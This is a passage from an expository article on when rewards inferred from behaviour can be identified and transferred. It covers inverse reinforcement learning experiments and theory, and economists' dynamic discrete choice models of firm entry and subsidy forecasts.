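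The researchers first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere, so it met the assumption by design. When restricted to rewards that depend only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward and still produced optimal behaviour after the researchers replaced the transition probabilities. Without the restriction, it recovered a shaped reward that rewarded the agent for repeating the expert's actions, and after the change the agent did only slightly better than one that acted at random.

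They also tested simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" that learns to run. The imitation test used 50 demonstrations and the original body, and the scores are averages over five attempts:

| Agent | Score on the original ant |
|---|---|
| Expert | 1,537.9 |
| Imitation learning without a reward (GAIL) | 1,358.7 |
| AIRL, unrestricted reward | 1,238.6 |
| AIRL, reward restricted to states | 1,089.3 |
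| Random actions | −108.1 |

For the transfer test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, then trained new agents on the rewards they had learned from the intact ant. With the restricted AIRL reward, the ant turned round and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the alternatives, the ant failed to move forward. GAIL's policy, which had been close to optimal on the intact ant, scored −58.8 when they transferred it directly.

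The unrestricted reward thus led to better imitation than the restricted one but worse transfer, so a researcher who ran only the imitation test would have chosen the wrong reward for transfer. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the gap in imitation was even wider, at 1,839.8 for the unrestricted reward and 891.9 for the restricted one. The restriction can evidently make the expert's behaviour harder to reproduce, so it may not suit every task.

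The unrestricted reward failed in a maze after the researchers moved a wall. The wall forced the agent to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test. The unrestricted reward led the agent back along the old path, which was now blocked. Only the restricted version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. A rival method, GAN-GCL, also failed the transfer tests, but it had already done badly on most of the original tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

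For some years the experimental evidence remained narrow. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the same transfer environments and described AIRL as the only method its authors knew of whose rewards had proved useful for transfer in continuous control. Later researchers have also kept the main assumption, that the true reward depends only on the state, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still relies on it to recover the reward up to a constant.

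*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the condition on the environment and finds that the training method also matters. It studies how well transferable rewards work with different policy-optimisation algorithms, and proposes a hybrid procedure for the transfer step. It lists BC-IRL as one alternative, which adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely. A close match in the original environment can't distinguish between the two rewards in the swap example, so any success at transfer must be due to something else, such as the form of reward the method allows. Lazzati and Metelli report that methods which choose an arbitrary compatible reward often fail to generalise, and cite Fu and colleagues' experiments as part of their evidence.

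## Rewards inferred from behaviour in several environments

Fu and colleagues could transfer a reward to the ant with disabled legs because they assumed the reward depended only on the state. An observer who doesn't want to assume this can watch the agent in a second environment. Watching it for longer in the first won't help, because potential-based shaping of the reward doesn't change softmax behaviour there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, extends this result from finite environments to continuous ones.

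### The agent's choice after the swap

Under softmax choice, behaviour in one environment is compatible with any value function $V$. A second environment has its own value function $V'$, but if the agent has the same reward in both, the two formulas for the reward must agree:

$$\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')=\sigma\log\pi'(a\mid s)+V'(s)-\gamma'\sum_{s'}p'(s'\mid s,a)V'(s')$$

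for every state and action. The observer knows everything here except $V$ and $V'$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns.

We can solve them for the agent who chose L when L led to A. Once in A or B, the agent stays there both before and after the swap, so $V'(A)=V(A)$ and $V'(B)=V(B)$. Write $c$ for the reward of the act L minus the reward of the act R, and $b$ for $\gamma(V(A)-V(B))$, the advantage of ending up in A. With $\sigma=1$,

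$$\log\frac{\pi(L)}{\pi(R)}=c+b,\qquad \log\frac{\pi'(L)}{\pi'(R)}=c-b.$$

Half the sum of the two left-hand sides is $c$, and half their difference is $b$. Before the swap, the agent picked L 73 per cent of the time, so $c+b=1$. The observer can now also predict the agent's choices in a third environment, where L leads to A with probability 0.8 and R leads to A with probability 0.3. The log-odds of L there are $c+0.5b$.

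| Share choosing L after the swap | Act, $c$ | Place, $b$ | Forecast share choosing L in the third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 73% | 1 | 0 | 73% |

If the agent always takes its best action, we learn only the signs of $c+b$ and $c-b$. If it takes L both before and after the swap, both are positive. In any environment where L and R lead to A and B with other probabilities, the advantage of L is a weighted average of these two numbers, so we can predict that the agent will take L. If the agent follows A instead, switching to R after the swap, $c+b$ is positive and $c-b$ is negative. Their weighted average can then have either sign, so we can't predict the agent's choice from the signs alone. With $b=1$, for instance, the agent takes L in the third environment if $c=0$ and R if $c=-0.9$.

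The calculation only works if the agent has the same reward before and after the swap and knows about the swap. An agent that hasn't noticed the swap will still pick L 73 per cent of the time, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it cares about the act. The observer can make the opposite mistake by watching one agent before the swap and a different one after it. If the first likes taking L and the second likes taking R, they could pick L 73 and 27 per cent of the time, as if both wanted to be in A.

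### When two environments fix the reward

Cao and colleagues prove that if the equations' solutions differ only by a constant, the reward consistent with both policies is either unique up to a constant or does not exist. If no such reward exists, the two policies contradict the model. A policy from a single environment can't contradict it, because any softmax policy there is consistent with some reward.

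Cao and colleagues stated their condition in a form that is hard to check. Paul Rolland and his co-authors, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its equations that are independent. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The two policies fix the reward up to a constant if and only if

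$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The rank can't reach $2n$, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an observer can check the condition before recording any choices.

The swap example does not satisfy this condition. With three states the rank would have to be 5, but it is 4. The agent is in the start state only once, so adding 10 to the reward of both actions there changes nothing in either environment. Environments with more movement between states satisfy the condition more often. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair satisfied it. Two versions of a 100-square grid also satisfied it,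 though they differed only in how often the agent moved to a random neighbouring square (40 per cent of the time in one and 20 per cent in the other).

Behaviour under two discount factors can serve the same purpose as behaviour in two environments. Suppose two agents have the same reward, but one is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the other is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Before the swap, the patient agent picks L 73 per cent of the time. The impatient agent also does so if they care only about the act, but it picks L just 53 per cent of the time if they care only about being in A, because it gives less weight to the later rewards. If only the discount factor varies, the reward is unique up to a constant when the matrices $T_{a_1}-T_{a_j}$, stacked together, have rank $n-1$. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is exactly the condition under which one agent's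 behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on the state.

Some rewards cannot be identified from behaviour, however many environments the observer sees. This happens whenever part of the state changes without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state, as the weather or the stock market does in many economic models. For example, if an agent gets an extra 5 units of reward on every rainy day, whatever it does, an observer cannot learn this from its choices.

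### Enough for the environment that matters

An agent's liking for rain doesn't matter to a forecaster unless the agent can make it rain. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when every reward compatible with two environments gives the same optimal policy in a third. Their answer compares two ranks. Write $M_{12}$ for the matrix above and $M_{123}$ for the matrix of the combined equations for all three environments. The prediction is definite for every possible reward if and only if

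$$\operatorname{rank}M_{123}=\operatorname{rank}M_{12}+n.$$

The third environment adds $n$ unknowns, the values of its own $V$. If the rank rises by exactly $n$, the new equations only determine those unknowns and do not restrict the reward any further. An observer would then learn nothing new about the reward by watching the agent in the third environment, so the observer can already predict the agent's behaviour there.

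The swap example meets this condition for the third environment in the table, even though it fails the condition for identifying the reward. The rank rises from 4 to 7. The unknown constant in the start state doesn't matter as long as the agent can't wait there or go back. If a new door led from A to the start, the constant would affect how attractive the door was, so the observer couldn't predict whether the agent would use it.

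Rolland and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulations. In a grid where the agent is blown about by wind it can't control, no number of experts identifies the reward. But after watching experts under four wind distributions, the observer could predict optimal behaviour under any other, and more experts added nothing. In a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. They still satisfied the condition for a third environment, in which the productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 in the first two.

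Restricting the form of the reward can restore identification. When Rolland and colleagues restricted their algorithm to rewards that were weighted sums of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, the firm's behaviour in the two environments determined the three weights exactly.

A change in the discount factor can ruin a forecast made from one environment. But the behaviour of two agents with different discount factors in the same environment is enough to predict a third agent with any other discount factor, if one of the actions commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if the agent's chances of reaching each state don't depend on which it takes first.

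### Environments that differ only slightly

All of these results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. Suppose that, instead of a full swap, L leads to A 99 per cent of the time and to B otherwise, and R does the reverse. An agent that cares only about the place picks L 72.7 per cent of the time, and one that cares only about the act picks it 73.1 per cent of the time. Given the exact policies, the equations separate the two agents as well as before, but an observer who has to estimate the policies would need about 50,000 recorded choices for those percentages to be two standard errors apart. After a full swap, a handful would be enough.

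Cao and colleagues had warned that estimation errors could make the equations unstable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a severe example with two states in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent wants to be in one of the states, but its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, yet the behaviour in both environments is also almost optimal for the exact opposite of the true reward, which penalises the state the agent wants. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on that opposite reward does very badly.

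They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The changes to the reward that leave behaviour in an environment unaltered form a flat space, like a line or plane through the origin. Each environment has its own such space, and a change leaves behaviour unaltered in two environments only if it lies in both spaces. The spaces always share the direction that adds a constant to every reward. Leaving that direction aside, let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between them. If $\theta$ is zero, the rank condition fails. If $\theta$ is small, some changes to the reward that don't alter behaviour in one environment barely alter it in the other.

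Suppose an observer recovers a reward under which each expert's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal. An agent trained on that reward then loses at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

in any new environment, by the standard of the true reward. The constant $C$ depends on the noise in the experts' choices, the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the number of states and actions. In this model the loss also limits how far the agent's behaviour can be from what the expert would do, so the bound is useful to someone who wants a forecast as well as to someone training a machine.

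Halving a small angle makes the bound four times as large. To compensate, the observer must cut $\hat\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value, which takes about 16 times as many demonstrations under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee. The constant can also be very large. For softmax choice, the bound includes the factor $e^{2R/((1-\gamma)\tau)}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ is the level of noise. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $R=\tau$, this factor alone is about 485 million. They note that the bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight, so it is better evidence about what makes transfer hard than about how much data a particular problem needs.

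They tested the direction of the effect on a windy grid. Two experts faced winds of the same strength from different directions, and the observer had between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. One test environment had no wind but reassigned the actions, much as our swap does. When the wind was stronger, the experts' environments differed more and the recovered reward transferred better.

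The same approach gives a guarantee for an observer with only one environment. If rewards are bounded, a reward learned there works approximately in environments close enough to it, where close means that the largest angle between the two spaces is small. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that inferred rewards can be unreliable after even a tiny change, because Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on the next state and ignored their magnitude, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit both.

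### Observers who choose the environments

An experimenter can often learn more by choosing the environments than by using two that are given. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) begin with an observer who can impose any transition probabilities. They assume that the agent acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer sees what the agent would do in every state.

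The observer first groups the states into pairs and lets the agent choose, within each pair, which state to remain in. Every experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. In each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a standard gamble, in which it can either stay there or take a chance $\alpha$ of ending up permanently in the worst state and $1-\alpha$ of ending up in the best. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each state until the agent is nearly indifferent. All the gambles run in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough to find the whole reward up to its scale and origin.

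Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. At each step, their algorithm picks the maze that is guaranteed to shrink the volume of the compatible set the most. They prove that it needs more mazes than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

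Reducing the volume is a sensible aim for someone who wants to know the reward itself, as Amin and Singh do. Someone who wants to forecast a choice may want a different experiment. For example, the holidaymaker's choice between the mountains and an even-chance ticket depends only on whether $t$ is above or below 0.5. An experiment that shows $t$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, rather than anywhere from 0 to 1, removes four fifths of the range but doesn't show which option the holidaymaker will choose.

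*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) moved the goal closer to prediction. A machine acts for the same person in one task after another and tries to minimise the number of tasks in which its policy surprises them by being worse than their own. Part of the reward belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks, and the rest is specific to each task. The number of surprises has an upper limit even if an adversary picks the tasks. The machine learns from each surprise that its current estimate of the reward is wrong, but it can do as well as the person in a task without knowing the true reward.

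Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend active choice to noisy experts and limited demonstrations. Each round, the observer asks for demonstrations in one environment from a fixed list. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that the expert follows the softmax rule with a known level of noise. The observer first goes through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

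With $N$ demonstrations in total, the worst loss across the listed environments is guaranteed to be at most proportional to $d^2/N$, ignoring logarithms and other things being equal. Here $d$ is the number of independent components of the reward that the listed environments can reveal between them. The length of the list doesn't affect this rate. For an observer who keeps cycling through the list, Villin and colleagues can guarantee only a rate that also grows with the list's length. The $d^2/N$ guarantee extends to environments outside the list if we add an error for any component of the reward that matters there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce that error.

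The comparison used simulated environments with 20 states. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for lists whose environments were all about equally different from one another and for lists that mixed near-duplicates with outliers.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
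|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments differed evenly, variety mattered more than clever selection. With the uneven lists, cycling through the environments was little better than copying the expert's behaviour from one environment. In both columns, the reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the behaviour, although inferring the reward is supposed to make transfer possible.

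In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. In such a maze, if it is open, a softmax expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. The proof requires an initial cycle whose length depends on the unknown reward, but the version without one did best. All the experts were simulated and followed the softmax rule exactly, so the results don't show how well the method would work on human behaviour.

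### One expert and data from the target

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees an expert act in only one environment, the source. The observer also has records from a second environment, the target. These show which states followed which actions, but include no rewards and no expert behaviour. For example, the source could be a closed test track where the observer watches expert drivers, and the target could be a city's streets.

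Hao and colleagues solve the equations for the source and target environments together. The obvious alternative is to estimate the reward from the source, then treat it as known and compute the best policy for the target, but any error in the first stage carries directly into the second. Their estimator seeks value functions that keep violations of the equations small, even when a test function puts the most weight on the states and actions where the violations are largest. Solving the equations together adjusts the source's solution to suit the target, which cancels the first-order effect of errors in the source's value function. Roughly, reducing such an error to a tenth of its size reduces its effect on the target to a hundredth, instead of a tenth. Sampling errors in the transitions of both environments remain. With unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, so the coupled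 method only improves precision. Tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

Hao and colleagues choose one reward from the compatible set in advance, without narrowing the set, by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. One common convention sets the average to zero in every state. In the swap example this makes A and B equally good, so the estimated reward is for the act, and the forecast would be that the agent still picks L 73 per cent of the time after the swap. Setting A's average above B's by the right amount would give a forecast of 27 per cent. The data can't show which convention is right, and a more precise estimator only brings the forecast closer to the one that the chosen convention implies.

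The source data must also cover the states and actions that the best policy in the target would use, or the guarantee becomes weak. For example, data recorded on a test track without pedestrians can't show how drivers behave around them.

### When the observer can't move the agent

Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory that can easily alter an object's friction or mass, or a driving simulator that can change the road conditions. Observers of whole economies rarely have such control. Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer without it can sometimes wait for the environment to change. If the agent adapts to the change while its reward stays fixed, the periods before and after serve as two environments. The observer has to be sure that tastes didn't change too, as the British households' tastes did when they drifted away from food.

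Sometimes the environment does not change. The Danish car tax that Rawat and Rust describe stayed high for so long that the observer in effect saw purchases in only one environment. The forecast of what Danes would do under a lower tax therefore depends on the form of utility function that Gillingham and colleagues assumed. Such assumptions can be reasonable, since a tax presumably affects buyers mainly through the price they pay. But other forms may fit the same purchases equally well, and the forecaster can find out how much the choice of form matters only by computing what each form predicts at the lower tax.

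## Firms responding to a policy not yet tried

Trying one form of utility after another is a slow way to learn how much the Danish car-tax forecast depends on the form assumed. For dynamic discrete choice models, a large class of models, economists can work out beforehand whether such an assumption affects a forecast and by how much. These models describe people or firms that repeatedly choose from a short list of actions, following the softmax rule. A classic example is John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines.

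### A firm that can enter and leave

Each year a firm decides whether to be in a market. Its payoff depends on the decision and on where it was the year before:

| Last year | This year | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | 0 |
| Out | In | $m-f-c$ |
| In | In | $m-f$ |
| In | Out | $z$ |

Here $m$ is the firm's variable profit, its sales minus the costs that rise with output. The firm pays the fixed cost $f$ every year it is in the market and the entry cost $c$ only in the year it enters. When it leaves, it gets the scrap value $z$ for its equipment, which can be negative if closing down costs money. We measure all payoffs in units of the noise, so $\sigma=1$.

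Suppose that each year 20 per cent of the firms outside the market enter and 90 per cent of those inside stay. The analyst knows from prices and quantities that $m=1$, and assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Under the softmax rule,

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}=m-f-c+\gamma D,\qquad \log\frac{0.9}{0.1}=m-f-z+\gamma D,$$

where $D$ is how much more a firm is worth if it starts the year in the market than if it starts outside. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $c-z=\log 36$, or about 3.58.

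We can find $D$ from the choice to be out. Under the softmax rule, the value of a state equals the value of any action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. A firm that leaves collects $z$ and is then in the same position as a firm that stayed out, so

$$D=z-\log 0.1+\log 0.8=z+2.08.$$

Putting this into the second equation gives $f+0.1z=0.67$. The analyst has two equations for three unknown payoffs. If the scrap value is one unit higher, the entry cost must be one unit higher and the fixed cost 0.1 lower.

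These changes cancel because together they work like a refundable deposit. The firm pays 1 more to enter, earns 0.1 a year on it while it is in the market, and gets the 1 back when it leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9 the deposit is worth exactly nothing, however long the firm stays. (It is also an instance of potential shaping, with a potential of −1 for being in the market.)

### Why analysts set a payoff to zero

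The same calculation works with any number of states, such as different levels of demand. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write the payoffs of every action in terms of those of one reference action. If the reference action is to be out, the equation is

$$r_{\text{in}}=M\,r_{\text{out}}+b(\pi),\qquad M=(I-\gamma P_{\text{in}})(I-\gamma P_{\text{out}})^{-1},\qquad b(\pi)=\log\pi_{\text{in}}-M\log\pi_{\text{out}}.$$

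Here $r_{\text{in}}$ lists the payoff of being in for each state, $\pi_{\text{in}}$ lists the probabilities of choosing it, and $P_{\text{in}}$ contains the transition probabilities that follow. The data determine $M$ and $b(\pi)$, but any $r_{\text{out}}$ is consistent with them, because the equation gives a matching $r_{\text{in}}$. In a one-off choice, $M$ is the identity matrix, so the data fix only the difference between the two payoffs in each state.

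Rust's bus model has two actions and 90 states in its standard form, so the analyst has to supply 90 of its 180 payoffs. Analysts usually set every payoff of the reference action to zero. For our firm, this sets the scrap value to zero, which makes the entry cost 3.58 and the fixed cost 0.67.

Analysts do this mostly because they have no better option, since firms' costs and scrap values hardly ever appear in the data. Rawat and Rust call an action with a known payoff an anchor action, and they warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". A model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed choices perfectly, so analysts can't detect the mistake from the fit.

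### A grant and a percentage subsidy

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show that an analyst who can't identify the payoffs may still be able to identify how agents would behave under a new policy. In our example of the firm, the government could encourage entry by paying every entrant a grant of 1 or by refunding 20 per cent of the entry cost.

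Start with a grant of any fixed amount $g$. It raises the payoff of entering by $g$ and also changes $D$ to a new value $D'$. The new log-odds of entering are

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}+g+\gamma(D'-D),$$

and the new log-odds of staying are

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+\gamma(D'-D).$$

As before, $D'$ is $z$ plus the logarithm of the ratio of the share of outside firms that stay out to the share of inside firms that leave. When we subtract $D$, the $z$ cancels, so the new behaviour depends only on the old behaviour, the grant and the discount factor, all of which the analyst knows. Solving the equations for a grant of 1 gives an entry rate of 29 per cent, whatever the scrap value.

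The same equations hold for the refund, with $g=0.2c$. But $c$ is $3.58+z$, so the analyst needs the scrap value to calculate how much an entrant would receive.

| Scrap value | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Entry rate with a grant of 1 | Entry rate with a 20% refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 0.67 | 29% | 26% |
| 5 | 8.58 | 0.17 | 29% | 37% |

Setting the scrap value to zero is harmless for the first policy, but for the second it could lead the government to expect an entry rate of 26 per cent when the true rate is 37 per cent.

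Setting $z$ to zero can even give a predicted effect the wrong sign. Suppose the data had shown that outside firms entered more readily than inside firms stayed. Then $c-z$ would be negative, and an analyst who set $z$ to zero would infer a negative entry cost. Cutting a negative cost by 20 per cent makes entry less attractive, so the analyst would predict that a subsidy for entrants reduces entry.

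A general test follows from the equation for the payoffs. Let the policy change the payoffs to $H_{\text{in}}r_{\text{in}}+g$ and $H_{\text{out}}r_{\text{out}}$, and let $M'$ be the matrix for the new transition probabilities. The new behaviour $\pi'$ must satisfy

$$b'(\pi')=C\,r_{\text{out}}+H_{\text{in}}\,b(\pi)+g,\qquad C=H_{\text{in}}M-M'H_{\text{out}},$$

where $b'$ is the function $b$ with $M'$ in place of $M$. The unknown payoffs enter only through $C$. If the analyst places no other restrictions on the payoffs, the forecast is definite exactly when every entry of $C$ is zero, a result that Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit to the 2021 paper.

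A fixed grant leaves the $H$ matrices equal to the identity and $M'$ equal to $M$, so $C=M-M=0$. $C$ is also zero for a 10 per cent subsidy on variable profit, because the analyst knows the profit and can treat the subsidy as a grant of known size. With the 20 per cent refund, $C\,r_{\text{out}}$ is zero for a firm inside the market and $0.2z$ for one outside, and the analyst can't determine this part of the refund from the data.

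Policies that change what happens after a choice generally fail the test too. One example is a rule under which half of all entrants lose their licence after a year, without compensation. Half the entrants would then, in effect, never get their refundable deposit back. Payoffs with a high scrap value and a high entry cost therefore predict less entry under the rule than payoffs with low ones, although both fit the old behaviour equally well.

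### Bounds in place of a normalisation

An analyst who doesn't want to guess the scrap value can still put bounds on the refund's effect. If neither the fixed cost nor the entry cost can be negative, $z$ is between −3.58 (set by the entry cost) and 6.74 (set by the fixed cost). The refund is then worth between 0 and 2.07, and the entry rate will be between 20 and 40 per cent. At the lower bound, entry is free and the refund has no effect. An analyst who also believes that firms don't lose money by closing can raise the lower bound on the entry rate to 26 per cent.

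Kalouptsidi and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*) do this for models of any size. The compatible payoffs are those that satisfy both the equation for $r_{\text{in}}$ and the analyst's assumptions, which must be linear equalities or inequalities. Many common assumptions are, such as that a cost is positive, that profit rises with demand, or that a payoff is the same in two states. The equation for $\pi'$ then gives the behaviour that each compatible payoff function implies under the new policy.

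A government usually cares about a single number $\phi$, such as the average time firms spend in the market. Its bounds are the smallest and largest values of

$$\phi(\pi',r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_{\text{in}}=Mr_{\text{out}}+b(\pi),\quad R_1r=q_1,\quad R_2r\le q_2,\quad b'(\pi')=C\,r_{\text{out}}+H_{\text{in}}\,b(\pi)+g.$$

$R_1$, $q_1$, $R_2$ and $q_2$ encode the analyst's assumptions. Unlike the bounds on consumer demand, the bounds on $\phi$ require more than a linear programme, because $b'$ is a nonlinear function of the new probabilities, but standard software can solve the problem even with many states. The authors prove that the possible values of $\phi$ form an interval if $\phi$ depends continuously on payoffs and behaviour, so the analyst needs only the two endpoints.

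They try the method on a firm much like ours, in a market where demand is either low or high and stays the same from one year to the next with probability 0.75. They generate the firm's behaviour from payoffs they have chosen: an entry cost of 5, a fixed cost of 0.5, a scrap value of 4.5, and a variable profit of 2 or 4 depending on demand. The policy is again a 20 per cent cut in the entry cost. They begin by assuming only that staying out pays nothing, that variable profits are known and that costs aren't negative. They then add the profit conditions: profit is no lower when demand is high, and a new firm doesn't recover its entry cost in its first year but would on average if it stayed for ever. Finally, they assume that the scrap value doesn't depend on demand.

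| Long-run change | True value | Costs not negative | With the profit conditions | With a constant scrap value as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the market (percentage points) | −6.4 | −12.4 to 0 | −12.4 to −3.4 | −12.4 to −4.2 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.09 | −0.17 to 0 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.17 to −0.06 |
| Value of the firm | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

The subsidy reduces the time firms spend in the market, and consumers lose as a result. Firms enter more often, but they also leave more readily because it is now cheaper to come back. Even under the weakest assumptions, the time they spend in the market cannot increase, and under the profit conditions it must decrease.

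The profit conditions also rule out the usual normalisation, which sets the scrap value to zero. With a scrap value of zero, the same behaviour would imply an entry cost of 0.5 and a fixed cost of 0.95. Even when demand is low, a new firm would then make 1.05 in its first year before entry costs, more than twice what it paid to enter.

The constant scrap value narrows the payoffs much more than the forecast. It reduces the compatible set from an area to a line, but narrows the forecast range for time in the market by less than one percentage point. Along that line, the subsidy could be worth anything from 0.67 to 2; its true value is 1. The upper limit comes from the original requirement that the fixed cost isn't negative.

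### Colombian exporters

In 2007 Das, Roberts and Tybout asked which kind of subsidy would do most for exports. Exporting resembles entering a market, since a firm has to find foreign customers before it can sell to them and then pay each year to keep them. Their model set scrap values to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs don't vary with economic conditions. On those assumptions, subsidies on export revenue gave the best return, followed by subsidies on fixed costs and then on entry costs.

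Kalouptsidi and colleagues repeat the analysis for 64 Colombian producers of knitted fabrics, observed every year from 1981 to 1991, using the same three sets of assumptions as in their own example. They measure a subsidy's return as the extra long-run export revenue per peso the government spends.

| Subsidy | Costs not negative | With the profit conditions | With a constant scrap value as well | 90% confidence interval, all assumptions |
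|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 13.5 to 18.0 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 11.0 to 13.7 |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 | 5.0 to 13.6 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate throughout because it adds a known percentage to recorded revenues. With the other two subsidies, the analyst doesn't know how firms would respond or how much the government would pay, since it would pay a percentage of an unknown cost.

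With the profit conditions, the revenue subsidy beats the other two. The conditions help most by ruling out very high fixed costs, since entry has to be profitable in the long run, and this limits what a subsidy on fixed costs can achieve. Confirming that entry subsidies come last requires assuming that scrap value is constant. Otherwise, scrap values might be high when export revenues are low. Weak exporters would then come and go while strong ones stayed, and a subsidy for entrants would increase exports more.

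The authors say in their introduction that entry subsidies could outperform the other types if scrap values vary. Their estimates don't support this for the revenue subsidy, because an entry subsidy returns at most 13.2 pesos, while a revenue subsidy returns 15.1. Entry subsidies may still outperform fixed-cost subsidies, since the ranges of their returns overlap. But the authors compute each range separately, and the payoffs that give an entry subsidy its best return may give a fixed-cost subsidy an even better one. To find out, one would have to compute bounds on the difference between the two returns, which the method allows.

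With only 64 firms, sampling error matters as much as the missing payoffs. Even with all the assumptions in place, the three confidence intervals overlap. The estimates also still depend partly on the original normalisation. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplement to “Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”*, which accompanied an earlier version, that they fixed the amount of noise in firms' choices at a value they had estimated with scrap values set to zero. The amount of noise determines how strongly firms respond to a given sum of money, so letting it vary as well could widen the ranges. The supplement also shows how to allow for an unknown discount factor and an unknown distribution of the noise, which again widens the bounds.

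### The same ambiguity in two fields

Rawat and Rust find that dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning organise their computations in the same way. An outer loop searches for the reward that best fits the behaviour, and an inner loop solves the agent's decision problem for each candidate reward. But the two fields tend to settle on one reward in different ways. Economists fix the payoff of one action, whereas Fu and colleagues assumed that their robots' reward depends only on the state.

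The robot assumption would be a poor one for our firm, because it would require a firm outside the market to get the same payoff this year whether it enters or stays out. The payoff then could not include an entry cost that could be measured from the data. Rawat and Rust remark that economic payoffs nearly always depend on the action.

Economists usually want to evaluate a particular policy, so they can write it down and check whether the normalisation affects that forecast. Researchers who train machines often can't name in advance the change they need to prepare for. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward was learned from city traffic. If that reward partly reflects the city's traffic patterns, the car may drive well there and badly in the countryside. They add that methods that learn a reward directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment,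 are not enough for forecasts in which the transitions change, because someone still has to specify the new transitions.

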